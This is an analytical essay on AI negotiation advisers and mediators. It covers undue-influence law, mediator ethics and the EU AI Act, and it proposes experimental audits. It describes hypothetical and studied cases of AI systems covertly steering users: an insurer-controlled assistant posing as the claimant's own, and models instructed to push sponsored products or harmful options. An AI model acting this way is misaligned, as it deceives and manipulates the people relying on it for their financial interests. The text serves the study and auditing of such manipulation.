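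The claimant could still try to prove abuse directly, perhaps from the insurer's instructions to the model. They would not have to prove disadvantage, although Lord Nicholls expected few disputes about harmless transactions. *Undue Influence* (2002), a note in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, adds that the English Court of Appeal later held that a complainant need not prove "but for" causation. The claimant, who would have accepted £5,000, would therefore not have to show that they would have refused £6,000 without the adviser.

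Advice from a solicitor would count against the claimant, but not conclusively, because a person can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under someone else's influence. If the claim succeeded, the court could set the settlement aside, but the claimant would normally have to return the £6,000 and start the dispute again, which few people would do to recover £500.

American law uses a similar test. Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary that many US courts follow, covers unfair persuasion when the persuader dominates the other person, or when their relationship justifies that person in assuming that the persuader won't act against their welfare. According to LexPlug's summary of *Russo v. Miller*, the court adopted this definition and allowed a woman to cancel a sale of land. She had a history of psychiatric illness, the buyers' undisclosed agents had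 persuaded her to sell, the price was grossly inadequate and she had no independent advice. An assistant that the insurer controls but presents as the claimant's own resembles an undisclosed agent, but a £6,000 settlement with a healthy claimant has little else in common with that sale.

Many tools belong to neither side, which makes it harder for a claimant to undo the agreement. Under section 177, the other party can keep its bargain if it acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and gave value or relied on the agreement. An insurer that paid £5,500 on an independent mediator's proposal would usually be safe even if the mediator was biased. An insurer that chose the mediator and saw its proposals every month would find it harder to show that it had no reason to know. The wives in *Etridge* had a similar difficulty. The influence came from their husbands but the banks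 held the security, so the wives had to show that the bank was on notice. The UK Supreme Court returned to this area in June 2025 in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, which Hill (2025) added to *Undue Influence*, a review of the leading cases.

### Self-determination in mediation

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), approved by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, start from self-determination, which means that nobody forces the parties to agree and each makes "free and informed choices" about both the procedure and the result. Suppose software proposes £5,500 because it has worked out that the claimant is behind on the rent, and the claimant accepts because the figure looks like a fair midpoint. Even if the settlement looks ordinary, the claimant's choice may be free but isn't informed, because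 the claimant doesn't know what the figure is based on.

A mediator must not undermine the parties' self-determination to raise the settlement rate, but an operator might instruct a model to maximise that rate. Mediators must also be impartial and disclose conflicts of interest. They should not agree to a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement, so an operator that charged only for successful cases would be using a kind of fee that human mediators are told to avoid. Self-determination extends to the process, so the parties should arguably decide whether the software proposes a figure at all.

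These standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, and they were written for human mediators. They also state that a mediator cannot personally ensure that every choice is free and informed. Professional bodies have begun to consider technology. AFCC, an association for family courts and mediators, had separate subcommittees on technology and self-determination when it revised its standards for family mediation.

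A mediator's duty of honesty is stricter than a negotiator's. *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026) discusses an opinion that the American Bar Association issued in October 2025. A lawyer representing the payer may call £6,000 a final offer even if the payer would go to £8,000, because everyone expects negotiators to bluff. A lawyer acting as mediator may report that the payer said this, but may not vouch for it if they know it is false, because parties take a neutral person at their word. If the same rules applied to software, the payer's AI assistant could write "this is our final offer" as a bluff, but an AI mediator could not vouch for it. A claimant who doesn't know whether they are dealing with the payer's assistant or a mediator can't tell how sceptical to be.

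Under the opinion, a mediator also shouldn't tell a party that a settlement is in their best interest. In Waldman's example, the mediator may predict that a court would award between $250,000 and $500,000, but may not add that the party should therefore take $400,000. Waldman doubts that this distinction achieves much, because an honest forecast can make the conclusion obvious. A model can influence a party even more easily without a recommendation, because a slightly lower estimate of the claimant's chance of winning is enough to lower the figure it proposes.

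Mediators have sometimes presented one party's idea as their own so that the other side won't reject it without considering it. Waldman thinks they now have to choose their words carefully if someone asks where the idea came from. Smartsettle Infinity automates this practice by letting a party disguise its package as the system's suggestion. However, the opinion applies only to lawyers, so it doesn't cover software companies.

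### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

EU law addresses software directly. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems, and a breach can now lead to a fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from 2025, break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

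- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

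If the invented dispute falls under EU law, a language-model adviser is clearly an AI system under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition requires software to infer how to produce its output, so a fixed formula for comparing bids probably falls outside it, as do hand-written menus like eBay's.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the condition about techniques covered only subliminal ones in the original proposal, and the final text added manipulative and deceptive ones after amendments from the European Parliament. The operator need not intend to manipulate anyone. The Commission explains that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, which a deliberately low anchor could do. It also lists "misdirection", where a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. An adviser that dwells on the missing receipts and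 never mentions the photographs of the damage might qualify.

The Commission considers persuasion lawful when it gives accurate and relevant information, explains what the system is for and leaves people able to judge for themselves. An adviser that gives true reasons for £6,000 but conceals the insurer's instructions meets only part of that description. The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties. That hardly fits a negotiation over one sum, where even an opponent who argues honestly for a lower figure is trying to get the claimant to accept less money.

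It's also unclear what counts as a decision the claimant would not otherwise have made. The claimant would have accepted £6,000 from anyone, because it is above their minimum. But without the adviser, they might have held out for £6,500. The ban covers the case only if the relevant decision is to settle at £6,000, rather than to settle at all. That seems the better reading, since choosing when to stop is most of a negotiator's job.

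Financial harm counts, and its significance depends partly on how severe it is, how vulnerable the person is and whether it can be reversed. The number of people affected also matters, but the Commission wants the effect on each individual to be material and significant. The ban may therefore not apply to an adviser that costs 10,000 claimants £500 each, even though they lose £5 million in total. The same loss is more likely to count as significant for a claimant who is behind on the rent. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which the Commission says can include being over-indebted. That ban also requires significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

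The phrase "material distortion" comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer protection law that defines it in almost the same way. The directive does not require significant harm. Regulators need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's. The Commission cites rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if a business distorts its presentation, and that an average consumer may be subject to cognitive biases (*Compass Banca*, 2024). Both rulings help someone argue that a default or an anchor distorted their decision.

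The directive may therefore be the claimant's best argument in EU law, if it applies. It protects consumers from businesses, so it would cover an eBay buyer or a policyholder negotiating with their own insurer. It fits less well if the claimant never bought anything from the payer's insurer, and it doesn't protect one company from another.

### AI in alternative dispute resolution

The AI Act also has a category of high-risk systems, which are legal but subject to duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. *Clashing Frameworks* (2025) explains that some uses of AI in alternative dispute resolution belong to this category if the process produces legal effects. The category includes systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law, as well as those used "in a similar way" outside court.

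In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) reviews. AI used in arbitration will usually be high-risk because an arbitrator's award binds the parties, while AI used in mediation typically won't be, because the outcome of mediation is not binding by itself. Tools for the parties and their lawyers, including AI advisers, coaches and delegates, are also outside the category.

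The Wolters Kluwer article calls the distinction between arbitration and mediation sensible, and the distinction does identify who can have a result imposed on them. But once both sides accept a software mediator's proposal of £5,500, they normally have a binding contract at a figure the software chose. If parties accept most of what the software proposes, their right to refuse makes less difference than the guidelines imply.

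These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but that July the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for dispute resolution and the other uses on the same list. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### What makes influence manipulative

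Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with manipulation, and the legal tests reflect some of the same disagreements. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Persuasion and coercion are different because the person knows about the argument or the threat. Software is well suited to hidden influence because people stop noticing tools they use every day. On this account, starting a claimant's slider at £3,000 to lower the demand is manipulative, and explaining the reason to the claimant would make it much less so.

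One objection is that people can manipulate each other openly. Suppose the payer keeps repeating that a decent person would have settled by now. The claimant can see what the payer is doing and may still give in out of guilt, which has nothing to do with what the claim is worth.

On a rival account, manipulation bypasses reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. This account explains what is wrong with the slider and the guilt trip, but it has trouble explaining why selective argument would be manipulative. The philosopher Moti Gorin has pointed out that manipulators can give people good reasons. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment, the agent reasoned honestly with the specialists even though a coin flip had determined its conclusion. If that was manipulation, the problem was that the agent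 would have argued just as well for the opposite conclusion.

Designers can argue that some influence is unavoidable. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue in *Nudge* (2008) that someone has to arrange the food in a cafeteria, and that any arrangement affects what people eat. A settlement form likewise has to list its options in some order, and if the parties don't agree on a payment date, some rule must supply one. On this view, the fact that a particular screen influences people is not in itself an objection to it, because every possible screen would.

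Even when an operator has to make a choice, that choice can serve the wrong party. An insurer whose template needs a payment date can put in 14 days or 90. If it puts in 90, the need for a date doesn't explain why. Operators can also avoid some of these choices. A form can leave the amount blank, and a mediator can ask whether the parties want a suggested figure.

Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off by their own judgment. That standard works for a cafeteria, but a default that gives the claimant £500 more costs the payer £500. For a tool that both sides share, a better test might be whether each would have accepted the design before knowing which side they would be on. A rule that splits the difference between bids could pass, but a 90-day payment date probably would not unless the payer gave something in return.

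### Five questions for six cases

These tests and arguments can be reduced to five questions about a tool:

1. Does the party know about the influence?
2. Whose interest does it serve?
3. Can the party refuse cheaply?
4. Can the party check the figure?
5. How much does the outcome move?

The hidden-influence account centers on knowledge, and mediators' ethics centers on both knowledge and impartiality. The relevant questions in contract law are whose interest prevailed, whether the person had independent advice (one way to check a figure), and whether the result is odd enough to need explaining. The AI Act adds a requirement for a minimum level of harm. None of them deals with all five questions equally well.

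| Case | Knows of the influence? | Whose interest? | Cheap to refuse? | Can check the figure? | Movement in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind bidding | The rule, usually; what a repeat player has learned, no | The rule treats both alike, but repeat players can exploit it | Before the bids match, yes; afterwards, no | The arithmetic of a midpoint, yes; Smartsettle's formula, hardly | Unknown |
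| eBay's dispute flow | The menus, yes; the automatic first appeal, no | eBay's, and often the users' | Yes, for buyers who know they can ask for a decision | Against the purchase price, yes; for larger losses, no | Unknown |
| Suggested prices | The figure, yes; how the platform chose it, often no | Often both the platform's and the seller's | Yes | For new goods, yes; for used ones, less easily | Listing prices move by about a sixth of the change in the suggestion |
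| Assistants in the chip game | The user, yes; the other players, no | The user's | With an adviser or coach, yes; with a delegate, no | The user's own gain, yes; whether a better trade existed, no | Access to the delegate raised group surplus by 0.084 of the maximum |
| Unequal or disloyal assistants | Often no | The better-equipped party's, or the operator's | With an adviser, yes; with a delegate, no | Hardly, from a single settlement | Swapping patience settings moved about 31% of the surplus between models |
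| AI mediators | The figure, yes; why the mediator chose it, often no | Both sides', in theory | Yes | Partly, though a forecast is hard to disprove | Unmeasured; up to £2,000 between two acceptable figures in the invented dispute |

In most of these cases, people can see the figure and refuse it, but they can't tell whether it is a good one, which makes the freedom to refuse much less useful. Players in the chip game sent most of the adviser's suggestions unchanged, and the specialists in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study usually followed the agent. eBay is a partial exception, because a buyer who paid $100 for a camera knows that a full refund is $100.

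A claimant can sensibly decide not to check the figure an AI aid suggests. Suppose a second opinion costs £300, and there is an even chance that the figure is £500 too low. Even if the claimant could recover the whole shortfall, checking would bring in £250 on average, which is less than it costs. An operator can therefore steer claimants with little risk that a rational one will check, as long as their expected loss stays below the cost of a second opinion.

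Whose interests a tool should serve depends on its role. An adviser should favour its user, so it is fair for a payer's own assistant to argue for the payer. A mediator should favour neither side. Marketplaces are harder to judge because they never promised to be on anyone's side, but a seller may well take a "suggested price" as advice.

### Where the tests conflict

Some hidden influence helps the person it affects. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which it considers outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely. English contract law would probably offer the smoker no remedy either, since giving up cigarettes doesn't call for an explanation. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the chatbot could still be manipulating its users. A mediator who used such a technique without asking would also deny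 the parties an informed choice. The chip game is a milder example, since its players may have earned more from trades that a hidden delegate proposed.

In a dispute over money, hidden help for one side also costs the other. Suppose a tool starts the claimant's slider at £7,000 to encourage a firmer demand. If the claimant chose the tool as their own adviser, the payer merely faces a tougher opponent, and the claimant might well approve of the method if they learned about it. But if both sides share the tool, the payer has good reason to object.

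Open influence can also do harm. Suppose the screen states that the payer's insurer supplies the assistant and has set it to keep settlements low. A claimant with no lawyer and overdue rent may follow its advice anyway. The influence is no longer hidden, so the account based on hiddenness gives little reason to object. The *Model Standards* would allow a mediator with a disclosed conflict to continue if all parties agreed, unless the conflict might undermine the integrity of the mediation. The House of Lords required more, because understanding a transaction doesn't prove that someone entered it freely. The AI Act's ban can likewise cover people who know about an influence but can't resist it. These stricter views seem right here, because a warning is only useful to a claimant who can get advice elsewhere.

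Disclosing that a delegate is an AI may also cost its user money, since players with an AI label earned less in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment. The AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, which protects the other party's ability to make an informed choice.

The tests come closest to agreeing when a claimant believes an assistant is their own but the payer's insurer has told it to keep settlements low. Such an assistant abuses the claimant's trust, hides a conflict of interest and gives a false impression of whose side it is on. Even so, £6,000 doesn't call for an explanation, £500 may not be significant harm, and the mediators' code doesn't cover advisers. The claimant's best evidence would be the insurer's instructions to the model or a comparison of its recommendations to hundreds of other people, but a single claimant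 is unlikely to have either.

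## How undue influence could be measured

An auditor who can observe hundreds of negotiations, and change what an adviser suggests in some of them, can measure how far the suggestions move people and who gains, which a single claimant can't do. The auditor can also run further tests to learn whether people would still agree if they knew how the adviser worked. Nobody appears to have published a complete audit like this for a negotiation aid, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

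### Randomising the suggested figure

Suppose the auditor recruits many pairs of people to play the invented dispute. A program suggests a settlement to both sides, and a coin flip decides whether the figure is £5,500 or £7,500. Pairs who see the lower figure settle at £6,200 on average, and pairs who see the higher one settle at £6,800. The anchoring index is therefore:

(£6,800 − £6,200) ÷ (£7,500 − £5,500) = 0.30

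The claimant's share of the surplus rises from 40% to 60%. For comparison, the index was about one sixth for the listing prices in *How Effective is Suggested Pricing?*

The measure comes from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995). Jacowitz and Kahneman first had a calibration group estimate some uncertain quantities without seeing an anchor. They then set their low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that both were unusual but believable. An auditor can do the same by having some pairs negotiate with no suggestion. If those settlements average £6,500 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £800, the two percentiles are about £5,670 and £7,330. The suggestions of £5,500 and £7,500 are therefore slightly more extreme than anchors set by this method would be.

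The pairs given no suggestion also show which of the two suggested figures affects settlements. If these pairs settle at £6,500 on average, each suggestion shifts the average by £300. If they settle at £6,200, the low suggestion has no effect and the high one causes the whole shift. The index is 0.30 in both cases, but only the second result would clear an insurer suspected of using low suggestions to reduce settlements.

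The index can't reliably measure how susceptible one person is to anchoring. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) draws on 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered several anchored questions. People who stayed close to one anchor were barely more likely to stay close to another. The average correlation between scores on different questions was 0.13, well below the 0.3 usually considered desirable. An auditor can therefore report that the suggestions moved settlements by £600 on average, but can't use the index to show that a particular claimant was easily led.

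To measure one person's response, the auditor can ask the claimant for a figure before showing the suggestion. If the claimant writes £7,000, sees a suggestion of £6,000 and changes to £6,700, they have moved 30% of the way towards it. Röseler and colleagues report that this kind of score is reliable, but they regard it as a measure of how people weigh advice, because the person's own first figure also acts as an anchor. Asking for that figure may make the suggestion less influential than in normal use.

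### Counting the negotiations that fail

The index covers only negotiations that end in a settlement, but the suggestion can also affect whether pairs settle. For example, 90% of pairs might agree when the suggestion is £5,500 but only 75% when it is £7,500, because some payers refuse to go that high. An impasse leaves both sides no better off than their reservation values, so it counts as a gain of zero.

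| | Suggestion of £5,500 | Suggestion of £7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average settlement | £6,200 | £6,800 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 75% |
| Claimant's average gain, with impasses as zero | £1,080 | £1,350 |
| Payer's average gain, with impasses as zero | £1,620 | £900 |

Among pairs that settle, the higher suggestion gains claimants £600. Across all negotiations, it gains them only £270 on average and costs payers £720. The £450 difference is lost because 15 more pairs in every 100 fail to settle, and each forgoes a surplus of £3,000.

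Researchers often ignore failed negotiations. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, found that 58% of 1,015 studies didn't mention impasses in their results. They recommend reporting the agreement rate, the average outcome among agreements, and the average outcome across all negotiations, counting each impasse as what the party could get without a deal. The omission could be serious outside the laboratory, since 55% of the 25 million eBay negotiations they cite ended without a deal.

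Looking only at deals can also show an effect that doesn't exist. The coin flip makes the two groups similar at the start, but the pairs who settle may differ. For example, a suggestion might affect whether pairs settle but not the amount they settle for. With the low suggestion, 90 of 100 pairs settle, at an average of £6,200. With the high one, 15 of those pairs walk away because their payers were the least willing to pay. They would have settled at about £5,600, so without them the average for the other 75 is £6,320. The auditor would see a rise of £120 that came only from those 15 pairs dropping out.

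Economists have the same problem when they study job training, because only people with jobs have wages to compare. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) builds on a solution by the economist David Lee. In the invented dispute, Lee's method estimates the effect on pairs who would settle whichever suggestion they saw. If every pair who settles after the high suggestion would also have settled after the low one, then 75 of every 90 settlements in the low group, or 83%, come from pairs who would settle either way.

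The auditor doesn't know which settlements those are, but can work out the extremes by removing the highest 17% in one calculation and the lowest 17% in another. If settlements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £800, the average for these pairs in the low group must lie between about £5,960 and £6,440. In the high group it is £6,800, so the suggestion moved their average by between £360 and £840. The index is therefore between 0.18 and 0.42.

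That assumption could be wrong. A claimant insulted by a suggestion of £5,500 might walk away, but settle if shown £7,500 instead. Semenova shows how to relax the assumption if facts recorded before the coin flip, such as whether the claimant has a lawyer, predict which suggestion makes a settlement more likely. Such facts can also narrow the range of possible effects, so an auditor should record them from the start.

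### Allowing for people who ignore the tool

Because people who use an adviser may differ from those who don't, the auditor should offer one to a random half of claimants and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If the offer raises settlements by £180 on average and 60% of claimants take it up, dividing £180 by 0.6 gives an average effect of £300 on those who use the adviser.

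Zhu and colleagues made this adjustment for the players in their chip game. Access to the delegate raised a player's own surplus by 0.028 of the group's maximum, and 64.6% of players used it for at least one offer. Dividing the gain by that share gives 0.043, though chance could explain both the original figure (p = 0.067) and the adjusted one (p = 0.061). This calculation counts players as users whether they delegated one offer or all three. Dividing instead by the share of offers that players delegated, which was about half, would give 0.057. An auditor should therefore decide what counts as use before seeing the results.

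Dividing in this way assumes that the offer affects only the people who take it up. As *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018) explains, data can't confirm this, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the offer. The auditor has to use knowledge of the setting to defend the assumption.

The assumption that access to an adviser affects settlements only through its use often fails in a negotiation, because the other side reacts. Suppose the payer knows which claimants have access and offers each of them £60 more, in case they use the adviser. Using it adds another £200, and 60% of those with access do so. The average effect of access is then £60 plus 60% of £200, which is £180. Dividing by 0.6 gives £300, which overstates the effect of use by £100 because it includes money that non-users with access received too. Zhu and colleagues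 acknowledge that their own adjusted figure combines the effect of a player's delegation with the benefits of other players' delegation.

Such spillovers can also affect who uses the tool, as *Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Network Interference and Noncompliance* (2020) points out. A claimant may open the adviser only because they suspect the payer has one. When spillovers are likely, it is safer to report the effect of offering the tool than the effect of using it. To measure the spillovers, the auditor could give access to 20% of claimants in some regions and 80% in others, then compare claimants without access between the two groups of regions.

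### How many negotiations a test needs

Assume that settlements have a standard deviation of £800. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, using a two-sided test that would give a false alarm 5% of the time if there were none. The number of deals needed in each group is about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (£800 ÷ shift)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table also gives the numbers for some other effects in the worked example.

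| Effect to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| £600 shift in the average settlement | About 28 deals |
| £100 shift in the average settlement | About 1,004 deals |
| Fall in the agreement rate from 90% to 75% | About 100 negotiations |
| £270 rise in the claimant's average gain, with impasses as zero | About 195 negotiations |
| £100 shift among users, if 60% of those offered the tool use it | About 2,790 deals |

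A university laboratory could detect the £600 shift in an afternoon. A bias of £100 a case would cost 10,000 claimants £1 million in total, but detecting it takes over 2,000 deals, and even more negotiations because some end without agreement. If the same claims handler settles many of the cases, the auditor needs still more, because that handler's settlements will tend to be similar. Recording an estimate of each claim's value beforehand and comparing the settlement with it can reduce the number of cases needed.

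### Separating influence from undue influence

Good advice should move people, so a high index is not evidence of undue influence. Suppose the claimant's own valuation is typically wrong by £1,500 and the adviser's by £1,000, with independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. The most accurate combination gives the adviser's figure a weight of:

1,500² ÷ (1,500² + 1,000²) = 0.69

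A claimant who moved only 30% of the way towards the adviser's figure would be underusing the advice. The auditor therefore has to find out who benefits from the figure, and whether people would accept it if they knew more or felt freer to refuse.

One sign of undue influence is that an adviser's recommendations consistently favour its operator. An honest but inaccurate adviser should err too high about as often as too low. Suppose independent valuers put claims at £6,500 on average, while the insurer's adviser recommends £6,000 on average and comes in below the valuers in 160 of 200 cases. Chance would not explain that pattern. If settlements move by 30% of the difference in recommendations (an index of 0.30), the £500 gap would lower them by about £150, assuming the index also holds for a gap this small. But the valuers may be too generous, or the adviser may be cautious because trials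 are risky. A better check is to run the same case files through the adviser twice, once under the insurer's instructions and once under neutral ones. Because the evidence is identical, a consistent difference must come from the instructions.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue. A random fifth of the books were marked behind the scenes as sponsored, which separated the operator's interest from the quality of the product. With no steering, about 20% of choices should have been sponsored books. The share was 22.4% when a search page put sponsored books near the top, and 61.2% when a language model was instructed to persuade people to choose them. An auditor could likewise pick at random which of two defensible settlement figures an adviser should promote.

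A shift towards the operator's interest doesn't necessarily hurt the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, each with one best option and three harmful ones. In financial decisions, people switched to the best option in 32% of cases after talking to a neutral agent, but in only 5% after talking to one with a hidden motive. This method works only when the best option is known. When two sides dispute a single sum, no option is best for both, so an auditor must judge an adviser by its user's average gain and a mediator by whether it favours either side.

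Satisfaction surveys would be a poor substitute for these tests. In the financial decisions, 87% of people found the agent with the hidden motive helpful, not far below the 97.5% for the neutral agent. Giving the agent a list of psychological tactics didn't increase harmful choices, so an auditor who searches an operator's instructions for such tactics may miss a harmful tool.

The auditor can test whether disclosure reduces the adviser's effect by telling a random half of claimants that the payer's insurer runs the adviser and wants low settlements. If the effect falls from £150 to £50 in that half, most of it depended on claimants not knowing. If it stays at £150, the adviser may have given good reasons, or claimants may have had nowhere else to get advice.

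Claimants may also not have understood the disclosure. Salvi and colleagues warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, and they labeled those books "Sponsored". Of the participants who were warned, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who were not, a difference that chance could explain. Even with the labels, participants' average accuracy in identifying the promoted books was only 35%. The auditor should therefore check that claimants understood whom the adviser works for.

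Revealing only that the adviser is an AI is a weaker test. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the label. The label gave no information about what the message's sponsor stood to gain.

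**Would people still agree if refusing were easier?** Small changes in wording can affect how often people walk away. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe two nearly identical experiments in which the impasse rate was 29% in the first and 1.15% in the second. The second experiment's instructions added that the goal was an agreement worth as many points as possible and stated the minimum participants had to gain. An adviser that calls an impasse a "failed negotiation" might also push people to settle.

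To test for pressure to settle, an auditor could remove any countdown, make "no agreement" as prominent as "accept", and explain that not settling can be a good result. If refusals then rose by 3 percentage points among people with a neutral adviser but by 15 among those with the insurer's adviser, that would suggest that many of the insurer's settlements depended on this pressure. The test won't detect harm to people who trust a bad figure, because they don't want to refuse it. Making refusal easier can also cause impasses that leave both sides worse off.

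Another measure is whether people stand by the agreement later. A week after the settlement, an auditor could show each party other figures that the evidence supports, the reasons for them and the AI adviser's instructions. Each party would then privately confirm the agreement or withdraw. Salvi and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking $1, then chose again after learning which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people an AI model had tried to persuade, compared with 1.2 points among those who had used a search page. Between 30% and 39% had kept the book at first, so the 5-point drop was a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

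Most participants therefore stood by their choice. But they could only swap the book for a dollar, not for the book they might have picked without the sales talk, and they did not get a week to reconsider. The share also fell by 5 points among people who had known about the sponsorship from the start, so some may have been reacting to the idea of manipulation rather than to new information about the book.

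A settlement test would need a comparison group, because a claimant who sees a good argument for £7,000 may want to withdraw from £6,500 even if nobody steered them. The auditor should show equivalent alternatives to people who settled with a neutral adviser and compare the two groups' withdrawal rates. Some people will confirm a bad settlement because they have already spent the money or can't face starting again, so a low withdrawal rate doesn't prove that the influence was fair.

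Showing the alternatives earlier might prevent some of the harm. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short added request from the user stopped all twelve models it tested from favouring sponsored products. It treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs policy attention. These results cover only what models recommend, not what people then choose. A claimant could ask for a table comparing the arguments for £6,000 and £7,000, but an operator who controls the adviser's instructions could still influence what goes in each column.

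An adviser that fails all these tests may still be legal, because some legal standards require more than a biased figure, such as significant harm to the individual.

### What evaluations of AI manipulation add

Experiments on AI manipulation in general have been larger than any on negotiation aids. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to change participants' views on public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while a comparison group read cards that were also one-sided. This control is useful for an auditor because it separates the effect of talking to a model from the effect of reading selective arguments.

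When the model was instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, 30.3% of its messages in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. But the two versions were about equally effective in these conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs, though this doesn't show that the appeals caused it. Counting manipulative phrases in an adviser's messages therefore can't replace measuring settlements. Akbulut and colleagues argue that the phrases still matter because manipulation can wrong people even when it fails.

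The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and its effects in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. An auditor shouldn't assume that an adviser that passes a test with American shoppers will treat British injury claimants fairly. An audit result may not carry over to a new model either. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. An operator that replaces the model behind its adviser should repeat the audit.

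### Covert influence can be the weaker kind

Hidden influence isn't necessarily more effective than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began arguing against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

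Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason is that covert arguments rarely came up. About 40% of the covert group never saw one, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Dividing the effect by the share of people the covert instruction reached, as in the adviser example, raises it only to 0.068. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. And researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, but a covert argument might have taken place weeks before the measurement. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate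 the effect of secrecy.

Salvi and colleagues came closer to isolating it, because their participants had the same task and the same kind of chat. Instructing the model to hide its attempts to persuade made the promotion harder to spot, but it also reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. Measured against the 20% expected by chance, this halved the model's effect.

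A claimant who opens an AI settlement adviser already wants to talk about the settlement, so the adviser can argue for £6,000 at length, whereas a chatbot has to wait for the right subject to come up. The adviser only has to hide whose interest the figure serves. This resembles the condition in which the model promoted sponsored books freely without revealing the sponsorship, and 61.2% of people chose one. An auditor who searched only for subtle tricks could miss this more effective kind of influence.

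Velez and colleagues found that people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it. They suggest that the risk of losing users may discourage companies from steering them. It would discourage an insurer much less, because most claimants use a settlement adviser only once.

### What an auditor would need from an operator

Outsiders can test an adviser with invented cases, but they can't see how it treats real claimants. Salvi and colleagues note that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. For a negotiation aid, the auditor would need:

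- **The instructions and settings**, including any patience setting, the model version and the date of every change.
- **The operator's financial interests**, such as who pays for the tool and whether its fee depends on a settlement or its size.
- **A record of every negotiation**, including impasses and cases that people abandoned. The record should show each suggestion, when it appeared, who saw it and what they did next.
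- **Facts from before the suggestion**, such as the type of claim, an early estimate of its value and whether the claimant had a lawyer.
- **Results for people without the tool**, ideally because chance decided who would get it.
- **A way to vary the suggestions at random** and to run old cases through the tool under different instructions.

The auditor would also need reservation values to calculate anyone's share of the surplus. Few people write them down, and asking a claimant for their minimum could itself affect the negotiation. The figures would also be valuable to the other side. The auditor could ask a small random sample and keep the answers from the operator. For everyone else, the auditor could still use the average settlement and the agreement rate to see how the suggestions changed the results.

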